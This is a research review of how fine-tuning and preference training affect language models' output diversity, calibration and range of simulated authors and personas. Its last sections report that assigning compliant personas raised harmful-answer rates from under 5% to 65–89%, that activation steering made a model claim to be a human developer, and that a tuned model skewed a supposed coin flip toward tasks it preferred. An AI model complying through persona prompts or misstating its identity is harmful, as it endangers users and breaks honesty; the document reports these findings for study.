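*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people, while the comparisons above all use a base model or another language model as the standard. It divides the chance that two of a model's responses to a question match by the chance that two people's responses match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means its responses are more varied than theirs.

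The study tested four small instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four were too narrow, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. On programming problems, where the study compared the structure of the programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied, so a model is not always too narrow for the task after instruction tuning.

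After SFT on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, the typical ratio for every model was within 10% of 1, the human level, on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from that level. The Qwen model that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

The study proves a bound that gives a reason to expect this. The gap between the two matching probabilities can be no larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1, which is a useful limit for a one-word survey answer. The bound soon becomes useless for longer texts, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 300-token story has a total divergence of 3, which puts the bound above 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities.

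The guarantee also depends on whose responses the model learns from. Training on a few thousand answers from survey respondents brought these models close to human variety, while training on 2.3 million examples from two other models removed most of the variety in Olmo's output.

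## What preference training does to calibration

Janus's 2022 report was about confidence as well as variety, because text-davinci-002 gave many of its tokens a probability above 99%. To test whether a tuned model's confidence is justified, researchers can check how often it is right on questions with factual answers, such as who wrote a novel. They can't test it this way when the model is writing a story, because there is no correct continuation.

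### Confidence, accuracy and ECE

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0, so the ECE is 0.125.

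A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If the same model had put 65% on all 200 answers, its ECE would be zero, since 130 of them are right, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which ones to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on how researchers group the answers. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that is far too sure of everything can still score well.

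Studies also differ in what they count as confidence:

- **Probabilities on answer options.** In a multiple-choice test, researchers read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.
- **Agreement among repeated samples.** If 40 of 50 samples name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 80%.
- **Confidence stated in words.** The model writes that it is 80% sure, or "fairly sure".

The same model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another, so anyone who claims that training damages calibration needs to specify which one they mean.

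### The first measurements

In July 2022, four months before janus's post on mode collapse, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They found that RLHF-tuned models were miscalibrated and that adjusting the temperature largely fixed this.

Suppose all the questions in the example above have two options. A temperature of 3.5 lowers a confidence of 95% to 70%, which is exactly right for the first group of answers. It also lowers 60% to 53%, which is slightly too low for the second group. The ECE falls from 0.125 to about 0.04.

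Such a repair works only if the tuned model's probabilities are still informative but wrongly scaled. This fits Christiano's suggestion that tuning mostly scales up the logits. His suggestion doesn't explain text-davinci-002's favourite numbers, whose order had changed, but it seems to describe the confidence of Anthropic's RLHF models fairly well.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the current evidence therefore comes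 from open models, which are much smaller.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Multiple-choice tests are convenient for measuring calibration because the whole answer is one token. In ordinary use, a model can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token's probability gives its confidence that the answer is Paris.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures a model's confidence by how often its answers agree. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and marked that group's answer right or wrong. They ran more than 650 of these evaluations on base and tuned models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters,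 using two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest, although they got far fewer questions right. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

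Their theory predicts this pattern, since pretraining and SFT use log loss and DPO does not. But the theory also requires that a model can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up with each answer, and some base models cannot. Training with log loss corrects an overconfident model by making its most likely answer slightly less likely. The model needs the estimate to do this because it writes one token at a time and has to start adjusting at the first token, before the answer appears.

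A model can easily predict its answer to a question about a capital city before writing it, but often can't do so for a long calculation, because the answer depends on steps it has yet to write. When the researchers had base models reason step by step on mathematics, the models were poorly calibrated even without preference training, because they were underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but had only a small lead over the others. For instance, if it appeared in 30 of 50 samples, the confidence was 60% and the accuracy was close to 100%.

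To test this explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the spread of answers a model would reach on a school mathematics problem, using only the problem itself. The base models whose spread was easy to predict were also better calibrated.

Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems too, but overconfident on harder competition problems. So even a tuned model can be underconfident or overconfident depending on how hard the questions are.

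### Mistakes made with near certainty

The largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines near-certain errors, the kind that matter most to someone relying on a model's confidence. Huang and colleagues asked the base and tuned versions of five open models 22,267 factual questions. About 12,500 concern people, places and works of varying fame, and the rest are trivia. Each model gave one answer per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. Huang and colleagues took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities as the model's confidence, and they called an error near-certain when this confidence was at least 0.95.

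| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

ECE rises after tuning in all five pairs, but the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain. In these results, the tuned models are 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, but a breakdown by dataset in the same paper, covering four of the five pairs, shows them 9 to 15 points more accurate. These accuracy differences can't both be right for the same set of answers. A fall in accuracy raises the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same, so if Mistral-Nemo's accuracy really fell by 10 points, that could explain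 about 0.10 of the 0.247 rise in its ECE. In both sets of results, every base model has an ECE below 0.1 and every tuned model has one of about 0.2 or more.

The confidence measure is an average per token, so it can be higher than the probability the model gave the whole answer. An average of 0.95 over a three-token answer, for example, means the model gave the whole answer a probability of only 0.86. Comparing models that write answers of similar length is therefore more reliable than interpreting any single value.

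Huang and colleagues made such a comparison with the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the open recipe that West and Potts used for their games. The model's answers were about three tokens long at every stage. The table below is calculated from their figures, with first-token entropy converted to bits.

| Stage | Answers given with near certainty | Share of those that were wrong | First-token entropy |
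|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7% | 4% | 5.2 |
| SFT | 14% | 8% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 24% | 12% | 3.1 |
| RLVR | 28% | 13% | 2.8 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common between the first stage and the last, rising from 63 to 852. Much of the increase occurred because the model was nearly certain four times as often, and most of its near-certain answers were right. The share that were wrong roughly tripled, so calibration did get worse, but by less than the increase in the error count suggests.

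The table also shows that SFT doubled the error rate among near-certain answers, even though SFT uses log loss. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. SFT on confident, correct answers can teach a model to sound equally sure about facts it never learned.

In a second line of models, based on Mistral-7B, answer length distorted the count of near-certain errors. The count fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model had started to answer in full sentences of about ten tokens. It spread probability across different phrasings, which lowered its average confidence even when it put high probability on the fact itself. When the threshold was lowered from 0.95 to 0.80, the SFT model's count was slightly higher than the base model's, at 1,473 against 1,341.

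Calibration worsened with more preference training. When Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same data, its ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. They also tried a version of DPO that limits how far training can push the preferred response above the rejected one. This version kept accuracy at 47.6%, but the ECE still rose to 0.363.

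Asking the model again rarely exposed these errors. At a temperature of 0.7, the tuned Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases, and the right answer appeared in only 7%. Among answers given with near certainty, agreement between ten samples barely distinguished right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535. Token probabilities did better, at 0.661, so they still contained a little information about the model's uncertainty that agreement between samples no longer showed.

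### Training or the chat format

Most comparisons of base and tuned models change the prompt format as well as the model. The base model gets plain text to continue, while the tuned model gets a chat with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of tuning from that of the format by also running the tuned models without the chat format. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

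They measured confidence in four ways. The first was the probability of each answer letter. For the other three, they showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked whether it was correct. They recorded the probability of the word "true", a percentage the model stated, or a phrase it picked from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

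| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

On answer letters, tuning accounts for 0.131 of the total rise and the chat format for 0.027. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the worse calibration. These figures are averages, and the rise in ECE varied widely between models. The ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose only from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of the smallest Gemma rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

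The base models' stated percentages were far less reliable than the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. Base models learn to predict text, and the percentages people write down are a poor guide to what a particular model gets right. So the claim that base models are well calibrated applies only to the probabilities they assign to answers.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check on three models and concluded that the near-certain errors came more from the changed weights than from the chat format, but their counts support this less clearly. For Mistral-7B, the errors rose from 63 in the base model to 1,630 in the tuned model with the chat format, and fell back to 864 without it. About half the increase remained without the format, compared with about a third for Qwen3-8B and only 15% for Llama 3 8B. The base models' prompts also included two worked examples, while the tuned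 models' prompts did not. Both studies found that tuning worsens calibration even without the chat format, but the share due to the format seems to depend heavily on the model and the measure.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then investigated why the format matters. They showed each tuned model a question with an answer already filled in, and changed only who appeared to have given it. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average ECE on all three measures.

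The researchers call this an ownership bias, although the models hadn't chosen these answers. They tested all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers attributed to the assistant were wrong, and a calibrated model's average confidence would have been about 25% no matter who supplied them. The extra confidence came from where the answer appeared in the conversation.

### Rewards for correct answers

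RLVR rewards correct answers, but that doesn't necessarily keep a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. A wrong answer usually earns the same reward however confident the model was, so training doesn't discourage confident mistakes any more than hesitant ones.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. The model's average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yet its expected calibration error (ECE) over five mathematics tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence.

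Ma and colleagues still describe this as a loss of calibration because a second measure, which counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. As they define it, this measure could never be larger than the ECE, but several of their values are. They probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the two results are compatible, because training left fewer answers in overconfident groups but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in those that remained. The trained model would be better for someone who uses every answer, but worse for someone who relies on its confidence to catch mistakes.

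They also report that what they call base models were overconfident on competition mathematics before any RLVR, with ECEs above 0.3. But the Qwen3-8B they trained had already been through post-training, so its starting point is not evidence about models that have only learned to predict text. The pretrained models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* were underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics.

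Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward includes it. Ma and colleagues had the model state a confidence after each answer and rewarded that number separately. The reward was higher the closer the confidence was to the truth, judged partly by whether the answer was right and partly by how many of the model's eight attempts at the problem were right. It affected only the tokens that stated the confidence, so the model could not increase this reward by changing its answers. Accuracy was about 61%, as good as with ordinary GRPO, and the ECE of the stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 with ordinary GRPO and 0.435 before training.

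### Repair by supervised fine-tuning

A later round of SFT can also undo much of the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. Its average ECE was 0.163 across seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and sorting news articles. Xie and colleagues measured the model's confidence from the probabilities of the labels when a task had fixed labels. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

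Confidence was almost zero where accuracy was low, then jumped almost to one once accuracy passed a certain level. Scaling up the logits would produce errors like these, since it pushes probabilities toward zero and one.

Xie and colleagues then trained copies of the model on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. SFT cut the average ECE to 0.034, bringing the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, making confidence better at picking out errors. GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

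The training data covered all seven test tasks, including the question of whether an answer was correct. If the model's answers to some kind of problem are right 60% of the time, training with log loss pushes it to put 60% on "Yes". The result therefore shows that SFT can restore calibration on tasks for which developers have answers to check, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. The choice of examples also mattered: training on the standard solutions to the school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

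Together with the Tulu 3 results, this suggests that SFT has no fixed effect on calibration. SFT doubled the error rate among near-certain answers in one model and nearly eliminated miscalibration in another. The difference plausibly comes from what the training examples teach the model about its own mistakes.

### Low entropy without overconfidence

These studies largely confirm one part of the 2022 observation. Tuned models are usually more confident about facts than their accuracy warrants, and preference training often makes this worse. But in janus's main examples, the model chose from a narrow range of the acceptable answers, which is a different problem.

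Christiano's example of a model that always says "Probably" shows how much the entropy of a model's output can differ from its uncertainty about a claim. Suppose the model considers each of 100 claims 80% likely, and 80 of them are true. If it says "Probably" every time, its output has zero entropy and its samples agree perfectly. Interpreting that agreement as confidence that the claims are true would make the model seem overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though the word "Probably" is about right.

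The alternative is a model that says "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the other 20%. Its entropy is 0.72 bits, and over many samples its agreement matches its accuracy. But each user sees only one answer, with no warning that it might be wrong, and that answer is right 68% of the time. For this kind of question, developers have good reason to want the lower entropy.

Lower entropy can improve calibration. If a base model gives its most common answer to school mathematics problems in 60% of samples, and that answer is nearly always right, the model would be better calibrated if it gave that answer more often. On the easiest test Ma and colleagues used, GRPO raised accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered the ECE from 0.075 to 0.054.

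ECE requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, so it doesn't apply when many answers are acceptable. A model that compares time to a river in every response isn't wrong about time, and it could still be perfectly calibrated on trivia. Early attempts at repair also suggest that miscalibration and mode collapse are separate problems. Adjusting the temperature fixed most of the miscalibration that Kadavath and colleagues found, but raising the temperature did not restore text-davinci-002's variety.

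The GPT-4 plots are therefore limited evidence about mode collapse. They show that post-training can make a model's probabilities too sharp on questions with one right answer, but not whether GPT-4 kept telling the same few stories.

One of the 2022 tests shows both a loss of variety and overconfidence. When reporting rolls of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the six, although all six numbers were acceptable answers. A fair die lands on six one time in six, so as a forecast, the model's confidence in a six was about 56 percentage points too high.

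## Whether the range of simulated authors and opinions narrows

A model that keeps giving the same answer may be simulating fewer people than before, or the same people more repetitively. Many readers of janus's 2022 report assumed it was simulating fewer people. Variety scores and calibration errors can't show which is happening, because they measure the answers without identifying whom the model is imitating.

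### The mixture hypothesis

If a base model can write as many different authors, its probability for a response y to a prompt x is a weighted average over them:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) × p(y | x, a).

The first factor is the weight of author a given the prompt, and the second is the probability that this author would write y. Suppose someone asks whether a town should build a bypass, and the base model gives commuters a weight of 50%, environmental campaigners 30% and shopkeepers 20%. If commuters say yes 90% of the time, campaigners 10% and shopkeepers 50%, then 58% of the model's sampled answers are yes. According to the hypothesis, preference training moves nearly all the weight to one author but doesn't change how each author would answer. If commuters get all the weight, 90% of the sampled answers are yes.

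In a comment on janus's post, Xuan described a language model as first sampling a conversational goal and then choosing words that serve it. In RLHF, raters give a single judgement of how good a response is, so goals that score well on that scale gain weight and the rest lose it. Xuan expected less collapse if raters judged separately whether a response was interesting, helpful or accurate. Christiano, another commenter, agreed that a base model does something like choosing a random goal, but he doubted that this was a good way to serve people with different goals. He thought users would rather pick the goal themselves or have the model balance several.

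In Gwern's version, the tuned model simulates a single agent. A base model has to infer from each text who is writing, but during RLHF every reward comes from the same reward model, which blends the judgements of all the raters. The tuned model therefore no longer needs to infer the author. Gwern compared this to starting every text with a code that names the same author, and he thought that author was an obedient, evasive clerk.

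Jozdien explained the tuned model's behaviour in terms of worlds rather than authors. On this account, the model behaves as if its training text came from a world with far more equivocation and far less hostility than ours. That would explain why the narrator of the greentexts keeps leaving, which avoids a hostile scene, and why edited answers return to the same ending. Jozdien reported that when the words "you are a murderer" interrupted a wedding toast, the text soon became wholesome again, because wedding toasts usually are. Jozdien found the model's bias toward certain random numbers the hardest observation to explain.

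The formula for RLHF's optimum partly supports the idea that preference training narrows the range of simulated authors. If the base model is a mixture of simulated authors, the optimum is a mixture of the same authors with different weights. Each author's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the average of exp(r(y)/β) over that author's responses. Suppose two authors start with equal weight, and everything one writes earns 0.5 more reward than anything the other writes. At a β of 0.1, the higher-scoring author ends up with more than 99% of the weight. The authors themselves also change, because each one's higher-scoring responses become more probable. A tuned model can therefore become narrower by simulating fewer authors, by making each author less varied, or both.

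The outcome also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asks for a campaigner, the base model already gives that speaker nearly all the weight, so training has little left to move. By this argument, preference training should change a model's default behaviour much more than its steerability, which is how well it takes on a perspective when asked. If only the default has changed, the bypass model's answers favour the road when the prompt names no speaker but still oppose it when the prompt asks for a campaigner. If the model has lost part of its range, its answers as a campaigner also favour the road, or oppose it only with a few stock phrases.

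### Opinions and dice

Part of a response's entropy comes from not knowing who the author is, and the rest would remain even if we knew. In the bypass example, uncertainty about the author accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.98 bits. For the roll of a fair die, it accounts for none of the 2.58 bits, because any honest author should report each number equally often.

Gwern used this distinction to explain why text-davinci-002 could still produce varied random numbers in a Python session. He held that tuning removes uncertainty about the speaker but leaves chance events random. If so, opinions should narrow while die rolls stay varied. The Python result fits this prediction, but the reported die rolls do not, because a six had a probability of more than 73%. The claim could still hold if the single agent lies about dice, but it would then rule out very few results. Neither result is direct evidence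 about RLHF, given the correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a newer test. In each prompt, a user is about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it tends to avoid. In one prompt, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The prompt stopped just before the result, and the tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, some with heads and tails swapped, it gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability than the other. Its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

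The coin is part of the user's message, so the Assistant, the character that answers users in a chat, doesn't control it. The result contradicts Gwern's claim that chance stays random and fits Jozdien's version better. One explanation that Marks and colleagues consider is that the model has learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like, which is close to a narrower set of worlds. Another is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show which stage of post-training caused the change.

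### Stories by different authors

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, tested whether tuned models could still write as different people. The prompts asked for a story and varied six things: the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, the intended reader, and the type of story. Three settings for each and two wordings of the request gave 1,458 prompts. Three OpenAI models each wrote one story per prompt at temperature 1, producing 4,374 stories. The models were davinci-instruct-beta, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF, text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which had further training for conversation.

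Hamilton then used a program that groups texts with similar vocabulary into topics. It found no coherent topic for most stories by the two older models, but the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo fell into many specific topics, such as one with the words "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred in that model's stories, whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo was close to losing the ability to vary the author of a text.

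The evidence of repetition is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Only gpt-3.5-turbo stands out, although Hamilton presents the three models as progressively more collapsed. Text-davinci-003 had already been through RLHF and looked much like the model trained without it, so something in the later conversational training may be responsible. The absence of a topic is also weak evidence of many simulated authors, because vague or rambling stories would also lack one. Hamilton did not test a base model, so the study can't show how many simulated authors there were before fine-tuning.

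GPT models have also had trouble imitating a specific poet. In 2023 Sawicki and colleagues asked several of them for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme or regular stanzas. Most of the models' poems had rhyming four-line stanzas. Even when the prompt included 17 of Whitman's own poems, only about a quarter of the models' poems avoided that form. Gwern suspected that raters had rewarded rhyme because it is easy to judge.

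If he is right, this is the second kind of narrowing in the formula, where training changes what an author writes without replacing the author. Suppose a base model asked for Whitman writes rhyming stanzas 2% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than free verse. With a β of 0.1, their share rises to 75% at the optimum. Naming the author would then do little to prevent the narrowing, because the reward favours rhyme whichever author is named. These numbers are illustrative, since Sawicki and colleagues had no base model for comparison either.

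### Simulated populations

The question matters in practice to social scientists, some of whom hope to replace survey respondents with language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), an influential early study, tested models with OpinionQA, a set of questions on subjects such as taxation, immigration and climate policy, on which demographic groups tend to disagree. The models did not reproduce a group's answers even when the prompt asked for that group's view. Later researchers also cite the study as early evidence that preference training makes answers more uniform. However, the models are now several generations old, and imitating a group poorly doesn't show that they lost an ability, since a base model might be just as bad at it.

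Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate differences between people from the variation in one person's answers. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. A person's two choices for a word were generally closer together than the choices of two different people, which indicates lasting individual differences. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each model, in some tests by describing a person's race, gender, home town, age and job in the prompt, and sampled two colours per word from each simulated person. People scored 15.82 on the paper's measure of individual differences, and every model scored far lower.

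The preference-trained models scored 0.495 lower on average than their counterparts. If this difference is on the same scale as the human score, it is about 3% of that score, so preference training explains little of the gap between models and people.

The measure also has a weakness, because it compares the gap between a simulated person's two choices with the average gap between different people but ignores which is larger. Suppose people choose between red and blue, and the gap between the two colours is 1. If half the people always choose red and half always choose blue, each person's own gap is 0 and the average gap between people is 0.5. If everyone chooses at random each time, the average gap between people is still 0.5, and each person's own gap is either 0 or 1, which also differs from the average by 0.5. Both populations get the same score, though only the first has lasting differences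 between people. This may be why unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt raised the scores more than descriptions of people did. Part of the drop after preference training could therefore be a loss of random variation.

The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the language models' probability by an average of 0.079. Unlike the human figure, the models' probability was not generally higher for politicians than for animals.

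All the models had 7 billion parameters, and almost all the comparisons were between models already tuned to follow instructions. The one base model gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tasks. The study therefore supports a modest further narrowing from preference training, but it does not measure how much diversity the earlier tuning had removed.

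Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, did test base models. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, and asked 45 models to predict how a described population had answered each question. A perfect prediction scores 100. A prediction that splits the population evenly across the options scores 0 on average, and worse predictions score below 0.

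Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which here include models with preference training, predicted people's answers better than untuned models on questions with broad agreement and worse on questions where people were divided. They attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning, the benefit of following instructions better and the harm of lower entropy. Lower entropy makes predictions sharper, which helps only when people largely agree. For example, if a dataset has two yes-or-no questions, on which people split 60 to 40 and 90 to 10, a model that predicts 98 to 2 on both scores −52 on the first and 68 on the second.

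Overall, the benefit was larger in the bigger models. The table shows three pairs for which they give both scores.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B (tuned with DPO) | 15.9 | 19.8 |

Small models could score worse after tuning. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored −21.4, worse than its base version and much worse than an even guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a tuned model, had the best score, 40.8.

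For base models, Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters. They asked tuned models to write out percentages for the options, because this gave consistently better predictions than the tuned models' token probabilities. A tuned model can thus describe more disagreement than sampling its answers would show. This suggests that tuning changed the models' default answers rather than removing their information about other people's views. But where people disagreed most, even the written percentages were worse than the base models' predictions, so the range of opinion the tuned models described had narrowed too.

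### What happens as descriptions get longer

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's characters became less distinct as their descriptions became more detailed. More detail should make them more distinct if the model can still take on many perspectives. The researchers began with characters defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. Each character answered the same questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token, to get one vector per character, then measured the average distance between these vectors.

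In a tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for the simplest characters to 5.90 for the most detailed. The table compares this decrease in base and tuned models.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 54% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 35% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 29% | 55% |

The contraction is much greater after tuning in all three pairs, but it also happens in every base model, so post-training can't be its only cause. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, and longer descriptions with the same attributes did not steadily reduce the distances.

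These percentages measure how much closer characters become as their descriptions grow, not the whole range of characters a model can produce. If a base model's distances fell by 35%, from 8 to 5.2, its detailed characters would be closer together than those of the tuned Qwen model, despite the tuned model's larger fall. Even that comparison would mean little, because activations in different networks need not have the same scale. Base models might also contract less simply because the description has little effect on their activations, so adding to it changes little.

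Bhattacharyya and colleagues also took pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data and tested whether the pairs that disagreed more also differed more in the models' simulated answers. The correlations were weak or negative, ranging from −0.37 for GPT-4o on ratings of websites to 0.30 for the base version of Qwen3-8B on OpinionQA. These figures probably understate how well the models track human differences in general, since a correlation tends to weaken when the test includes only the pairs that disagree most.

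Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight tuned models play 1,144 characters, each defined by 26 attributes ranging from age and politics to hobbies and appearance. In character, the models filled in a personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans, and counted a person as covered if at least one character's answers were as close to theirs as those of the most similar human respondents. The best model covered 80% of the people and the worst 6%. Using more characters barely increased coverage.

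But the characters in these populations did differ from one another. In most of the models, characters described as high in a trait reliably scored higher on it than those described as low, often by a very large margin. For Qwen3-32B, the gap averaged 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary human groups, which is a little unfair because those groups weren't chosen for their trait scores. Comparing the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait would give a gap of about 4, so the model exaggerates the differences between its characters even by that standard.

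The results also varied by task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play, chose the middle option for 84% of its questionnaire answers but used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios. In the self-introductions, characters mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their social class only 23%. The models seem to keep the attributes that are easy to express and drop many of the others. The idea that only one simulated author remains doesn't capture this loss of detail within individual characters.

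Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, because a base model can't reliably follow an instruction to play a character, so its failure to play one would be hard to tell apart from the effect of having no post-training. Murthy and colleagues ran into this obstacle and had to drop a base model. Xiao and colleagues could still compare models before and after extra training on fictional characters. That training reduced the share of people the simulated population reached in both model families they tried, from 47% to 16% in one and from 64% to 56% in the other. In the second family, reinforcement learning then lowered the share from 56% to 38%.

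### The Assistant as a default

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and sampled 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector, then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as reviewer and analyst at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The model's default character was almost at the reviewer end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others they checked.

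The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activations of the default character and those of the other roles. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activations as it writes can push it towards or away from the Assistant. Qwen 3 32B normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model, when asked to be a debugger and give its name, but when pushed away from the Assistant it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made some models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

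Prompts alone could also move a model a long way. Models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of harmful questions when asked directly, but to between 65% and 89% when the prompt assigned a character likely to comply. In ordinary conversations, the latest user message largely predicted where the reply fell on the axis. Requests for code kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers them to it".

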